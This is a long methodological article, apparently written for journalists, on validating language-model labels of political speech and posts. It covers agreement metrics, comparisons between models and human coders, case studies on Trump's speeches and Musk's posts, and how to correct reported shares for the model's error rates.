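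Some experts regard all-or-nothing words as a sign of advancing age, but such words also suit an angry campaign speech. Baker and Freedman reported no count of them for any other politician, so readers couldn't tell whether the increase was unique to Trump.

The Times then turned to a model. According to the award entry, reporters used Cheatsheet to score more than six million words of speeches for rambling, fixation and profanity, and drew a closely vetted set of examples from the results. A word list could find most of the profanity but not the rambling, because a speaker can wander off the subject in ordinary words. The vetting guarded against errors in the quoted examples, but not in any claim that such passages had become more common.

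Baker and Freedman published a further analysis on November 1, 2026, when Trump was 80. This time, according to *Trump, 80, Shows Fresh Signs of Decline in Damning New Analysis* (Esposito, 2026), a model assessed more than 6,500 passages for rambling and incoherence, using a rubric (a codebook for scores) informed by manual review. A Korean report, *"트럼프 발언, 거칠고 장황해져"…비속어 10년 새 2.5배* (정, 2026), has the fullest set of figures outside the Times. The table compares these figures with those from 2024.

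| Change since 2016 | Analysis of October 2024 | Analysis of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a speech | 45 to 82 minutes | 42 to 85 minutes |
| All-or-nothing words | up 13 percent | up 19 percent |
| Swearing | up 69 percent | from 6 to 15 words per 10,000 |
| Rambling passages | no figure | 2.5 times as frequent |

The all-or-nothing counts are consistent. The newer analysis puts the rise since 2024 at 5 percent, and a 13 percent rise followed by a 5 percent rise makes about 19 percent. The swearing counts differ, because the newer analysis gives 14 swear words per 10,000 for 2024, more than double the 2016 rate, while the older one showed a rise of only 69 percent. The Times may have lengthened its list of swear words or included more of the 2024 campaign. Either way, even a simple word count depends on definitions that readers need to see.

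What the rambling figure means depends on its denominator. Freedman told CNN that Trump now goes into rambling, digressive passages "about two and a half times more often". If that means per speech, most of the increase comes from speeches doubling in length, and the rate per minute has risen by only about a quarter. If it means a larger share of passages, speech length does not affect the figure. A Washington Post count from May 2026, described by Raw Story, is clearly per speech. The median was 37 digressions in Trump's second-term addresses, up from 10 in his first term. The White House defended the president's language as a sign of authenticity.

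정 also reports that rambling has changed little since 2024. So the increase came in the eight years before Trump turned 79. The scores don't support a headline about recent decline, although two years may be too short to show a gradual change.

These measures cannot easily show whether age is the cause. Bradford Dickerson, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, told the Times in 2024 that a change from a person's own baseline within a few years "raises some real red flags", though such changes can also come with normal ageing. By that standard, the Times was right to compare Trump with his earlier self. But much else had changed since 2016, including his job and perhaps how often he kept to a script. Trump may also have learned that crowds enjoy the swearing. Terry Moran, a former ABC journalist quoted by Esposito, believes he curses to make up for duller speeches.

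Comparing Trump with other speakers would rule out some of these explanations, and Language Log wanted the Times's rally themes to include such a comparison. *Donald Trump's words*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, compares Trump's public addresses from 2015 to 2024 with those of other presidential candidates and world leaders. Trump's use of violent words had risen above that of every other democratic politician in the study. His use of words about economic performance had fallen, but so had that of presidential candidates in general. Without the comparison, both changes would have looked unique to Trump.

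Even a perfect rambling score with a perfect comparison group would measure speech, not fitness for office. The White House physician reported in May 2026 that Trump had scored 30 out of 30 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short screening test, according to 정. That is more direct evidence about cognition than a speech, though such a test can miss a decline in someone who started well above the pass mark. "We're not doctors," Freedman said on CNN, before adding that some medical experts see the swearing as a sign of age-related disinhibition. IBTimes UK's *New Analysis of Trump's Speeches Finds More Profanity and Rambling* (2026) also states that the analysis could not determine the cause.

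The evidence supports reporting that Trump's speeches are longer and more profane than in 2016, and probably more digressive. A reporter who wants to write about Trump's fitness needs additional evidence. Roll Call's *Is Trump Going Senile* (2017) charted the reading level and speed of Trump's speech over 37 years but, despite its title, offered no opinion on why they had changed.

### When a simpler method is better

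Anyone with the same transcripts and word list can repeat the Times's count of swear words and get the same number. A model's score for rambling is harder to reproduce, because another model or rubric may give a different result. A reporter should therefore count words when the wording itself is the subject of the story, and use a model when people can express the same thing in many ways.

In February 2026 the Times quoted Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez at a conference in Munich with every "um" and "ah" left in, although its guidelines tell writers to omit them. Rahul Bhargava, who teaches journalism at Northeastern University, wanted to know how unusual that was. He explains his method, which he calls a "genAI-last" approach, in the Data Culture Group's *Whose Quotes Get Cleaned Up*.

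Ordinary software collected the stories 45 of the most visited American news sites published on the same day and removed duplicates, leaving 8,066. Bhargava used a language model only to pick out the quotations and match them to speakers, because there was no good ready-made tool for that. On a few stories he had labelled by hand, the model's precision and recall were both above 95 percent. A few lines of code then searched the 36,045 quotations for the two syllables. Only eight quotations, or 0.02 percent, contained "um", and Ocasio-Cortez was the only politician among their speakers. Bhargava went back to each story to confirm the quotation and the speaker. The project took about a day.

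Bhargava acknowledges that a larger project would have needed more hand-labelled stories and repeated runs of the model. The order of the steps is another weakness. The model copies out the quotations before the search for "um", and it may omit an "um" that the search would otherwise have found. Rereading the eight hits cannot reveal such omissions, but searching the original articles for "um" as a separate word would, without a model. The model would still be useful for identifying the speakers and counting the quotations without an "um".

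The study shows that printing a politician's "um" was very rare that day. The question in its title is harder to answer, because other politicians may have hesitated just as often and editors removed it, or they may have been reading from prepared remarks. Bhargava points out that he had no raw transcripts. Finding out whose quotations get cleaned up would require comparing the printed words with the recordings.

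## How model labels compare with human coders

People and models may apply the same codebook differently. Studies find that models agree closely with human coders on simple questions, such as whether a tweet is about a given subject. Agreement varies much more when the label requires interpretation, and some of the highest published scores come from samples that make agreement easy.

### How researchers score agreement

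The most common score is F1, which combines precision and recall in one number. It is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. In the earlier example of 100 disciplinary orders, precision was 73 percent and recall 80 percent, which gives an F1 of 0.76. F1 ignores the items that people and the model both leave unflagged, so a program that always answers "no" scores zero even if most of its answers are correct.

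F1 has two weaknesses. It doesn't show whether a model flags too much or too little, because swapping precision and recall leaves it unchanged. It also falls when the category is rare. The same model's F1 drops to 0.46 in the example of 1,000 orders, where two-thirds of its flags were wrong. For tasks with several categories, researchers average the F1 scores. A macro average counts every category equally, while a weighted average counts each in proportion to its size and so can be high even if the model fails on all the rare ones.

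F1 treats one set of labels as correct. To compare two coders without assuming that either is correct, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two reporters each mark 10 of 100 posts as insulting, and they both mark six of the same posts. They disagree about eight posts and agree about the other 92. Chance alone would give about 82 matches, with one post marked insulting by both reporters and 81 by neither. Kappa is the improvement on chance divided by the largest possible improvement, here (92 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.56. If each reporter had marked half the posts as insulting, chance agreement would have been 50, and the same 92 matches would have given a kappa of 0.84.

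Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of coders and to numerical scores. *Populism Meets AI* (Jung, Chatterley and colleagues, 2025) cites the usual thresholds: an alpha of at least 0.8 means the data are reliable, and an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions.

### Topics, names and sources

The broadest recent test is *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026), which ran nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 34 political science tasks with texts that people had already labelled. Most tasks had 500 items. GPT-5.5 matched the human label on 95 percent of tweets when judging whether they concerned content moderation, and on 97 percent of news snippets when choosing among seven forms of protest. The best model matched the human label on only 74 percent of statements from party platforms when choosing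 among 21 policy topics. The commercial models' mean F1 score fell from 0.70 on the simplest tasks to 0.57 on the most complex.

A better model would probably not close most of this gap. In Hilbig's test, the average scores of the four strongest models were within about 0.02 of each other, while the best score on each task ranged from 0.46 to 0.97. If the models' ability were the main limit, the stronger ones should have scored further above the others. The gap may instead come from inconsistent human labels, or from instructions that leave out something the coders knew. For most tasks, Hilbig wrote the prompt from a codebook or a description because the original instructions were not available in a usable form. Many of the datasets are also public, so the models may have seen the answers in training, which would inflate their scores.

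iMEdD, a journalism organisation in Athens, has published one of the few comparisons made during actual reporting. Before the Greek elections of May and June 2023, it collected 171 campaign speeches by six party leaders. *Towards Hybrid Intelligence in Journalism* (Troboukis, Kiki and colleagues, 2024) describes how software translated the speeches into English and GPT-3.5 then labelled each paragraph. At least two journalists checked the labels for topic and for whether the paragraph criticised opponents or set out the party's agenda. A political scientist and a journalist checked the other labels. The team published its results within a day of each speech.

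| Label | GPT-3.5's accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commonest label |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 94.2% | 40% |
| Criticism or agenda | 89.3% | 61% |
| Topic (33 choices) | 61.7% | 26% |
| Level of polarisation | 87.4% | 86% |
| Level of populism | 89.8% | 96% |

A paragraph about hospital wages could reasonably go under health, employment or the economy, which may partly explain the low topic score. When Troboukis and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on their own corrected labels, it did only slightly better than the language model. They still concluded that the language model fell short of what political reporting requires, and people reviewed every topic label before publication. They also praise the model for picking out the names of people, parties and places, but give no accuracy figure for this.

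All these percentages are probably too high, because the reviewers started from the model's answer and changed it if they thought another was better. A tired reviewer is likely to let a plausible answer stand. *AgoraSpeech* (Sermpezis, Karamanidis and colleagues, 2025), the dataset built from the project, has the same problem. It has more than 31,000 annotations, according to iMEdD's *From newsroom experiment to research benchmark*, and combines automated output with human validation. Testing a new model on it therefore partly measures how well that model agrees with GPT-3.5. In Hilbig's test, Mistral Small, a free model that runs on a laptop, matched 92 percent of the labels for criticism or agenda.

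Independent labels are a fairer test, and two studies from 2026 used them. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covers 726,566 posts on X from the weeks around the 2024 American election. Three of the study's annotators separately labelled a random sample of 100 posts with one of ten campaign issues, and reached an alpha of 0.84. A small free model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a weighted F1 of 0.81. However, the annotators had looked at model output while revising the prompt, and if they used the same 100 posts for the final test, the score overstates the model's accuracy. The sample was also too small to test the rarer issues. The model assigned 0.2 percent of all posts to gun policy, so 100 random posts would most likely include none.

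*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o's topic labels with those of three trained research assistants. The assistants sorted 250 segments of American television news, each about 800 words or five minutes long, into 12 topics. Their average kappa with one another was 0.66, and GPT-4o's average kappa with them was 0.70, so the model agreed with a typical assistant about as well as another assistant did. Some disagreement is unavoidable because segments this long often cover more than one story and the coder must choose one topic.

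Models have done worse at tracing who said what in a news story. *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (Vincent, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 34 articles containing 557 statements attributed to sources. Six graduate students annotated the articles after a short training exercise, and the lead author corrected their work. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, found 76.6 percent of the statements. The better models correctly named the source for about 80 percent of the statements they found.

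A model did much better at finding quotations in Bhargava's test, but quotation marks make direct quotations easy to find. Vincent and colleagues also counted paraphrases, documents, unnamed groups and anonymous sources. When an anonymous source leaked an email, for example, the models at first named the email's author as the source instead of the leaker. The researchers reduced such mistakes by prompting the models to search for one type of source at a time, starting with the hardest.

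Models scored lowest on identifying a source's justification, the words that tell readers why a person is in the story. No model got more than about 35 percent right. In a story about crowds at an airport, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recorded that a passenger lived locally and studied at Northeastern University, but left out that an airline had bumped her from an overbooked flight, which was the reason for quoting her. Some errors occurred because models often put a person's job title in the justification column instead of the title column. Counting the two columns together raised Claude's score to roughly 50 percent. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well do better. The scores also reflect only what the models missed, because the researchers did not deduct points for statements a model wrongly attributed to a source.

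### Sentiment, rhetoric and populism

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) did much to popularise the use of language models as coders. The model it tested is now obsolete, but its tweets about content moderation are still useful for comparing an easy and a hard question about the same texts. In Hilbig's test, GPT-5.5 was 95 percent accurate on the easy question. On the hard question, which side a tweet took, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was only 65 percent accurate.

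Sentiment can also be hard to label. The best model matched the human label on 72 percent of tweets about Supreme Court rulings, far below the 94 percent that GPT-3.5 achieved on the Greek speeches. A paragraph of a speech offers more context than a tweet, which may explain some of the gap. But GPT-3.5 is the weaker model, so its higher score also supports the suspicion that the Greek reviewers, who saw its answers first, were lenient.

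Labeling what a remark does in an argument is harder still. *Analyzing Biases in Political Dialogue* (2025) divides transcripts of the 2024 presidential debates into short units and tags the function of each. Only 70 percent of the AI-generated tags matched those of experts, and the researchers used the experts' tags for the rest of their analysis.

The television study has the most detailed results on rhetoric. Dutta and colleagues asked GPT-4o and the three research assistants whether each of the 250 segments used any of eight strategies, such as criticising Republican views, blaming Democrats or using inflammatory language. Measured against the assistants' majority vote, GPT-4o's F1 scores ranged from 0.705 to 0.853. Agreement between the model and the assistants was statistically indistinguishable from agreement among the assistants.

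The lowest F1 was for negative sentiment towards Republican views, where precision was 83 percent but recall only 61 percent. GPT-4o missed about four in ten of the segments in which most of the assistants saw such criticism. Precision was higher than recall for all eight strategies, so the model flagged fewer segments than the assistants did. This may be because the prompt limited flags to strategies that were "substantially present". Recall also differed between the parties, which matters for any comparison of them.

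Language models have produced some of their best and worst results when labelling populism. Political scientists commonly define populism as rhetoric that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. In the Greek project, GPT-3.5 was less accurate than a program that labelled every paragraph low in populism. Troboukis and colleagues had given the model a definition written by the political scientist and removed the speakers' names to reduce bias, but it still tended to overrate how populist the paragraphs were. Many people expected a polarised, populist campaign, but the corrected labels showed little polarisation or populism. The uncorrected labels could have changed the story by making that expectation look more accurate than it was.

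A newer model does not necessarily solve the problem. On 500 sentences from Italian party manifestos, Mistral Small did best of Hilbig's nine models, with an accuracy of 90 percent but an F1 of only 0.455. A program that never flagged a sentence would have been about as accurate. The two scores imply that Mistral Small flagged about 20 sentences correctly and made about 48 mistakes.

Jung and colleagues had much better results with whole speeches. They took 12 speeches by leaders in Britain, Turkey and Montenegro that trained coders had already graded from 0 (little or no populism) to 2 (strong populism throughout). Three coders had graded each Turkish speech, and two had graded each of the others. The researchers adapted the coders' training course into a long prompt containing the definition of populism, the grading rules and ten sample speeches with the reasoning behind each grade. The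 samples included a speech by Tony Blair graded 0 and one by Evo Morales graded 2.

Each model graded every speech five times. GPT-5, in its high-reasoning setting, differed from the average human grade by a mean of only 0.15 points. Alpha across its five runs and the average human grade was 0.97. Meta's Llama 4 Scout had an alpha of 0.87 across its own five runs, but only 0.65 when the researchers included the human grades. A reporter who ran Scout several times would have found it fairly consistent and might have wrongly concluded that it was accurate.

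The result for GPT-5 is good evidence that a detailed prompt can convey a difficult concept. But the sample is very small, and most of the British and Montenegrin speeches scored close to zero, so the four Turkish speeches supplied most of the variation that the models had to reproduce. Most of the models also scored speeches with no populism slightly too high and the most populist speeches too low. This hardly affects a ranking of speeches, but it makes the difference between a moderate and a demagogue look smaller than it is.

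Grading whole speeches was also easier than the Greek or Italian task, because a speech gives a model many chances to notice a theme, and one misread passage barely changes the grade. Whether a single sentence such as "they have forgotten you" is populist depends on who "they" are. A model's good scores on whole speeches are therefore weak support for a story that counts populist sentences.

These studies also show that a low alpha can be misleading. Among the human coders alone, alpha was 0.96 for the Turkish speeches and zero for the British and Montenegrin ones, even though the coders disagreed little. For example, if two coders grade four speeches and every grade is zero except for one 0.3, alpha is exactly zero. The speeches vary so little that this one small difference is as large as chance would produce. Newsrooms should therefore publish the raw agreement and the number of items in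 each category alongside any chance-corrected score.

### Ideology and party positions

Models do well at placing texts on a scale from left to right. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4o score each television segment from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative) and compared its scores with those of human assistants. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts a large disagreement as worse than a small one. Kappa averaged 0.87 between the model and the assistants, and 0.88 among the assistants.

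The researchers' choice of segments raised both figures. They drew about equally from every part of the scale, although most television news is far from the extremes. Of more than 86,000 segments that GPT-4o had scored, only nine fell between 0 and 9. Sampling evenly is a sensible way to test the whole scale, but coders can easily tell a 15 from an 85. The result is weaker evidence about whether a model can distinguish a 48 from a 53, which a story about bias on the evening news at ABC or CBS would require.

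The main evidence on political parties comes from Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, an article for the *American Journal of Political Science*. They had models read each party's manifesto, summarise what it said about an issue and score the party's position. They compared the scores with surveys of experts on six subjects, including immigration, the environment and economic policy. The correlations were typically between 0.87 and 0.92, close to what one would expect between two separate expert surveys. When they repeated the exercise three months later, the new scores correlated above 0.95 with the first set.

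A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If a model placed every party two points to the left of where the experts put it, the correlation would still be perfect. This shift would matter to a reporter who wants to call a party "far right" because its score passes a threshold, but not to one who wants to know which party is furthest right on immigration.

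The models diverged from the experts on decentralisation, meaning how much power should go to regional and local government. Benoit and colleagues explain that parties systematically avoid stating unpopular positions in their manifestos. The experts presumably knew from other evidence what the parties wanted, while the models had only the text. Both sets of judgements could be right, because the experts were judging the parties' positions and the models were labelling what the manifestos said. A reporter can therefore rely on the model's reading to write that a manifesto says little about regional power, but needs votes, speeches or interviews as well to write that the party does not want to weaken the regions.

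In a heading in their summary of the article, the researchers claim that models can locate policy positions "Better Than Experts". The correlations cannot show this, because they use the experts' scores as the standard. Their support comes from coalition agreements, for which no expert scores exist. For these agreements, the models' estimates matched theories about where a coalition's policy should fall between its members' positions more closely than traditional hand-coding did. This is encouraging, but it is evidence of accuracy only if the theories are correct.

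### What "as good as a human" means

How well a model compares with human coders depends first on who the coders are. A 2023 paper compared ChatGPT with crowd workers, people who label items online for small payments and usually with little training. A single crowd worker is a low standard, though combining several workers' labels can produce a high one. If five workers are each right 70 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote will be right about 84 percent of the time. Adding workers doesn't help if they all misunderstand the category in the same way.

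Experts are less likely to misunderstand the category, but Jung and colleagues point out that those who rate parties in surveys often have firm views about which politicians count as populist, and these can influence the ratings. Researchers compare models with both experts and crowd workers, sometimes in the same study, so "agrees with humans" can mean different things. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tests OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Luna among other systems, compares scores for 18 British manifestos with the judgement of experts. It compares scores for 36 European Parliament speeches about coal subsidies with an average of crowd workers' scores across six languages.

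When Dutta and colleagues report that GPT-4o was indistinguishable from a person, they mean that replacing one of the human assistants with the model would not have noticeably changed the level of agreement. This is a reasonable test and more informative than F1 alone, but a poor model could have passed it if the assistants had agreed poorly with each other. With only 250 segments, the test could also have missed a modest difference.

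Agreement also does not rule out an error that people and models share. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that if GPT-4o leans liberal, their research assistants might lean the same way. Three students at one university are more alike than the audience of a television network, and a high kappa among them may partly reflect that similarity.

### Who decides which label is right

Most of these studies settle disagreements between coders by majority vote or discussion and treat the result as the correct label. Some researchers object to this for subjective categories, a position known as perspectivism. For example, if a politician writes, "Judge Ortiz should go back to law school," two coders might call it an insult and a third ordinary criticism. A majority vote would record an insult, as if all three had agreed. Perspectivists argue that the third coder is not mistaken and that the disagreement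 is a fact about the post. They would keep every coder's label and check whether a model's answers reflect the range of opinion.

The objection is much stronger for some labels than for others. People may reasonably disagree about whether a remark is insulting, but there is little room to disagree about whether it names a judge. Disagreement can also come from carelessness or a badly written rule. Cao and colleagues had their annotators discuss the posts they had labelled differently, and then clarified the codebook, particularly for broad categories such as "democracy". This is the right way to deal with an unclear rule, but it can hide a real difference of opinion if one coder gives in.

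Data journalists tend to share the IRE guide's more practical view that the reporter's own judgement is the standard. The Greek project shows the appeal of this view. Troboukis and colleagues thought that GPT-3.5 overrated populism because it applied a broad sense of the word, not the specific definition from political science. Many Greek voters might have agreed with the model's ratings. But the newsroom had chosen and published a definition, so readers could see what its figures meant and disagree with them.

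A reporter's judgement is a reasonable standard for what a category means, but a particular reporter may apply the category inconsistently. For instance, they may be quicker to label a remark as an insult when it comes from a politician they are investigating. The model's accuracy will then partly measure how well it imitates that reporter's habits.

A newsroom can find out whether disagreement comes from the model and its prompt or from the codebook by having two people label the same sample with the same codebook before either sees the model's answers. If the two people reach a kappa of 0.85 with each other and the model reaches only 0.55 with each of them, the model or the prompt needs work. If the two people reach only 0.55 with each other, a better model won't help, because the newsroom has not yet decided what it is counting. It can rewrite the codebook and try again. If careful coders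 still disagree, it can report the disagreement or choose a narrower category, such as posts that call a judge corrupt.

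## From a checked sample to a published number

A good codebook lets a newsroom decide whether any one label is right. To publish a count, the newsroom also has to use an evaluation set to estimate how often the model's labels are wrong and how much those errors change the total.

### Building the evaluation set

The sample must be random and come from the whole collection. Checking only the flagged items would repeat the mistake of Blair and Maron's lawyers, who never saw what their searches had missed. palewi.re's *Evaluation*, the testing chapter of the course for journalists, warns that spot checks are not enough. It uses one line of code to save 250 random records as a spreadsheet. The reporter then types the correct category beside each one.

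The person labeling the sample should not see the model's answers. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. Some saw labels suggested by a model, and others worked unaided. Those who saw suggestions adopted many of them but worked no faster. When the researchers graded the model against these workers' labels, its measured performance rose significantly.

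Expertise does little to protect annotators from being swayed by a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators working alone agreed with a model 43.9 percent of the time, and those who saw its suggestions agreed 71.5 percent of the time. Some of the suggestions may have been good ones that the experts would otherwise have missed, but labels made this way are not an independent test of the model. Showing annotators the model's answers is an easy mistake to make, since the answers are usually in the next column of the same spreadsheet. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the model's verdict.

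Reporters also have to keep the items for the final test apart from those they use to improve the prompt. The IRE guide tells reporters to label a random subset, compare their labels with the model's answers and, if the accuracy is poor, change the model or the prompt until it is good. It doesn't mention a second sample. Suppose a reporter tries ten prompts on the same 100 items, and each prompt would be right 90 percent of the time in the long run. By luck alone, the best of the ten will typically score about 95 percent. A reporter who publishes that figure in good faith will still overstate the accuracy by about five points.

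Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, divide the labelled items into three parts. The researcher uses 10 to 20 percent to draft prompts, 40 to 60 percent to choose among them, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent once, to test the chosen prompt. At the drafting stage of their running example, a model graded how specific students' study goals were, and its grade was one point too high on seven of the first ten conversations. Its explanations showed that it was also giving credit for measurable goals. Clearer instructions eventually raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.22 to 0.89.

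With 400 labelled items, however, this division leaves only about 100 for the final test, which is too few for a rare category. palewi.re keeps 67 percent for testing, which suits a newsroom better if it has only one or two prompts to choose between. Fang and colleagues also advise deciding in advance what score would be good enough, so that the researcher has a reason to stop revising.

The test results should include precision and recall for each category, because overall accuracy can hide errors in one of them. In palewi.re's sample output, the model sorted 168 payees from campaign spending records and got 93 percent of them right, but only two of the eight it labelled as bars were bars. A story about politicians' spending in bars would have counted four times the true number. The model's recall for bars was 100 percent, but the sample contained only two bars, and a model that finds only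 a fifth of all bars could still find both by luck.

### The Washington Post's count of Elon Musk's posts

The main finding of The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's online posts show him increasingly focused on race and whiteness* (2026) is a count of labels made by a model. The paper analysed 65,918 of Musk's posts on X from January 2023 to mid-April 2026, including 5,146 retweets and 31,663 replies. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled posts that concerned race or racism, white people as a distinctive group, or European and majority-white countries potentially losing their character.

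Many of the replies can't be understood on their own. In September 2025, for instance, Musk answered "Yes" to a screenshot claiming that white people had to choose between being conquered and reclaiming their nations. The Post therefore gave the model the text of each post, any text in its images and, where relevant, the post Musk was answering.

According to the Post, around 850 of Musk's posts over the latest seven months, or 6 percent, were about race. That was nearly triple the rate of the previous two years. He posted about race on 166 of 197 days, and more than half of the posts used the word "white". One that drew more than 17 million views began, "Whites are a rapidly dying minority." Heidi Beirich of the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism and Ashley Jardina, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, described Musk's positions as white supremacist. Musk, Tesla and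 SpaceX did not respond to requests for comment.

The model's category covered any post about racism, which is much broader than white supremacy. The Post was right to base the white supremacy characterisation on quoted posts and named experts, and to use the count only to show how often Musk raised the subject of racism.

To test the labels, the Post checked 400 posts by hand and found that the model was 93 percent accurate. If the 400 were a random sample, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 400), or about 2.5 percentage points, so the accuracy was probably between 90.5 and 95.5 percent. The margin depends almost entirely on the sample size, so it would be nearly the same if Musk had written a million posts.

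The methodology note gives neither precision nor recall. It also doesn't explain how the Post chose the 400 posts or whether it had used any of them to adjust the prompt. The IRE guide, by the journalist who did the analysis, recommends a random subset.

If 6 percent of posts are about race, a program that never flagged anything would be 94 percent accurate, slightly better than the model's 93 percent. The accuracy rate also doesn't determine the true share of posts about race. Of every 100 recent posts, the model flagged six and, at 93 percent accuracy, labelled seven wrongly. The true share could be as low as 1 percent, if all six flags were wrong and the model missed one post, or as high as 13 percent, if all six were right and it missed seven.

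### Two models with the same accuracy

A hypothetical case makes the problem clearer. Suppose that exactly 100 of 1,000 posts are about race, and that two models label them.

| | Low-recall model | High-recall model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 65% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 3.9% | 7.2% |
| Posts correctly flagged | 65 | 95 |
| Posts missed | 35 | 5 |
| False alarms | 35 | 65 |
| Accuracy | 93% | 93% |
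| Share reported as about race | 10% | 16% |

A newsroom using the high-recall model would overstate the total by 60 percent but report the same accuracy in its methodology note as a newsroom that got the total right.

The low-recall model's total is right only because its misses and false alarms happen to be equal, and they stop being equal when the true share changes. If the true share is 5 percent, the model's estimate is 7 percent, and if it is 20 percent, the estimate is 16 percent. A fourfold increase would look like little more than a doubling, even though the model had not changed.

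### Correcting the reported share

A newsroom that knows the two error rates can work backwards from the reported share to the true one. Let p be the true share, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. The model flags a fraction r of the posts that belong to the category, which make up p of the collection. It also flags a fraction f of the rest, which make up 1 − p. The reported share q is therefore

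q = rp + f(1 − p) = f + (r − f)p

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f).

For the high-recall model, this is (0.16 − 0.072) / (0.95 − 0.072), or 10 percent, which is correct. For the low-recall model, it is (0.10 − 0.039) / (0.65 − 0.039), also 10 percent.

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and medical researchers use corrections of this kind to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. The paper shows that an uncorrected share is too high when the true share is below f / (f + 1 − r) and too low when it is above. For the high-recall model in the example, that threshold is 59 percent, so the model will overcount nearly anything a reporter is likely to look for.

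The formula also helps with the Musk story, even without the missing figures. The model flagged just over 2 percent of Musk's posts in the two earlier years, so even if all those flags were wrong, its false-alarm rate was about 2 percent. It flagged six of every 100 recent posts. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, at least four of those six were about race.

The increase looks solid too. The ratio of the true shares in the two periods equals the ratio of the reported shares after subtracting f from each. Recall cancels out as long as it is steady. If the false-alarm rate was 1 percent, the true increase was from about 1.1 to 5 in the same units, or four and a half times, so steady errors would make "nearly triple" an understatement. The claim would be doubtful only if the model had become more likely to flag Musk's posts for reasons other than their subject, for example because Musk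 had begun replying to different people.

The 6 percent figure is less certain. If no more than two of the seven errors in every 100 posts were false alarms, the model missed at least five posts, and the true share was 9 percent or more. The model would then have found fewer than half of the recent posts about race. Alternatively, the 400 posts may not have been a plain random sample. A careful tester might well add extra posts about race, because a random 400 would contain few. In that case, the 93 percent accuracy applies only to that mixture, not to the whole collection.

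The count of 166 days could be too high. Musk posted about 72 times a day, so a false-alarm rate of only 1 percent would produce at least one wrong flag on about half of all days. The newsroom could fix this by reading all 850 flagged posts, which would take a few hours. One confirmed post is enough to count a day, and the newsroom could report the number of confirmed days as a minimum.

### How uncertain the error rates are

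The formula treats recall and the false-alarm rate as known, but a newsroom has to estimate both from its sample. If 10 percent of posts are about race, a random sample of 400 contains about 40 of them, and the estimate of recall depends on those 40 alone. A model that finds 26 has a measured recall of 65 percent, but its true recall could easily be anywhere from 50 to 78 percent. As recall rises across that range, the corrected share in the example falls from 13 percent to 8 percent.

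The false-alarm rate comes from the other 360 posts and is accurate to within about two points. This margin is much smaller than the other rate's, but it matters just as much because it applies to nine-tenths of the collection. Allowing for the errors in both rates, the margin on the corrected share is 3.8 points, so a newsroom should publish the result as "between 6 and 14 percent".

Measuring recall well takes a lot of labelling. To measure a recall of about 80 percent to within five points, a newsroom needs nearly 250 posts that truly belong to the category. If one post in ten belongs, the newsroom has to label about 2,500 randomly chosen posts to find that many.

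A corrected share can even be impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used the formula to estimate the share of recommended films and products that did not exist in the catalogue. For the film data, one of the two error rates was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected shares came out below zero. A reporter can tell that a negative share is wrong, but would see no sign of a problem if an estimate based on three examples came out at a plausible 8 percent.

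*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when recall is not much higher than the false-alarm rate, because the formula divides by the difference between them. If a model flags 60 percent of the posts that belong and 40 percent of those that don't, a one-point error in the reported share becomes a five-point error in the corrected share.

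Comparing two groups is even harder, because each group's share has its own uncertainty. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compared two conditions in an experiment on language models. An automatic scorer showed a gap of 11 points between them, which fell to 3 points after correction, with an interval from −15 to +20. The paper concludes that the corrected figure cannot support a headline. The same is true of many gaps between politicians that a newsroom might want to publish.

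Reporters who are uneasy with formulas can estimate the uncertainty by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of points made by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. In a sample of 164 pairs that people had checked, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of the 94 others. The researchers drew new values for both rates 10,000 times, within the range that such small samples allow, and recalculated the share of similar pairs each time. The middle 95 percent of the results gave the interval. They also redrew whole papers instead of single pairs, because pairs from one paper tend to resemble each other. A newsroom that samples whole speeches should redraw whole speeches for the same reason.

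All of this assumes that the error rates are the same throughout the collection, as the study of reviewers had to assume for 65,704 pairs. Over three years of posts, a politician may start using new slang or coded phrases that the model recognises less often, and a single recall figure would not show the change. Fang and colleagues recommend labelling enough items from each period or source that the researcher plans to compare.

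### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

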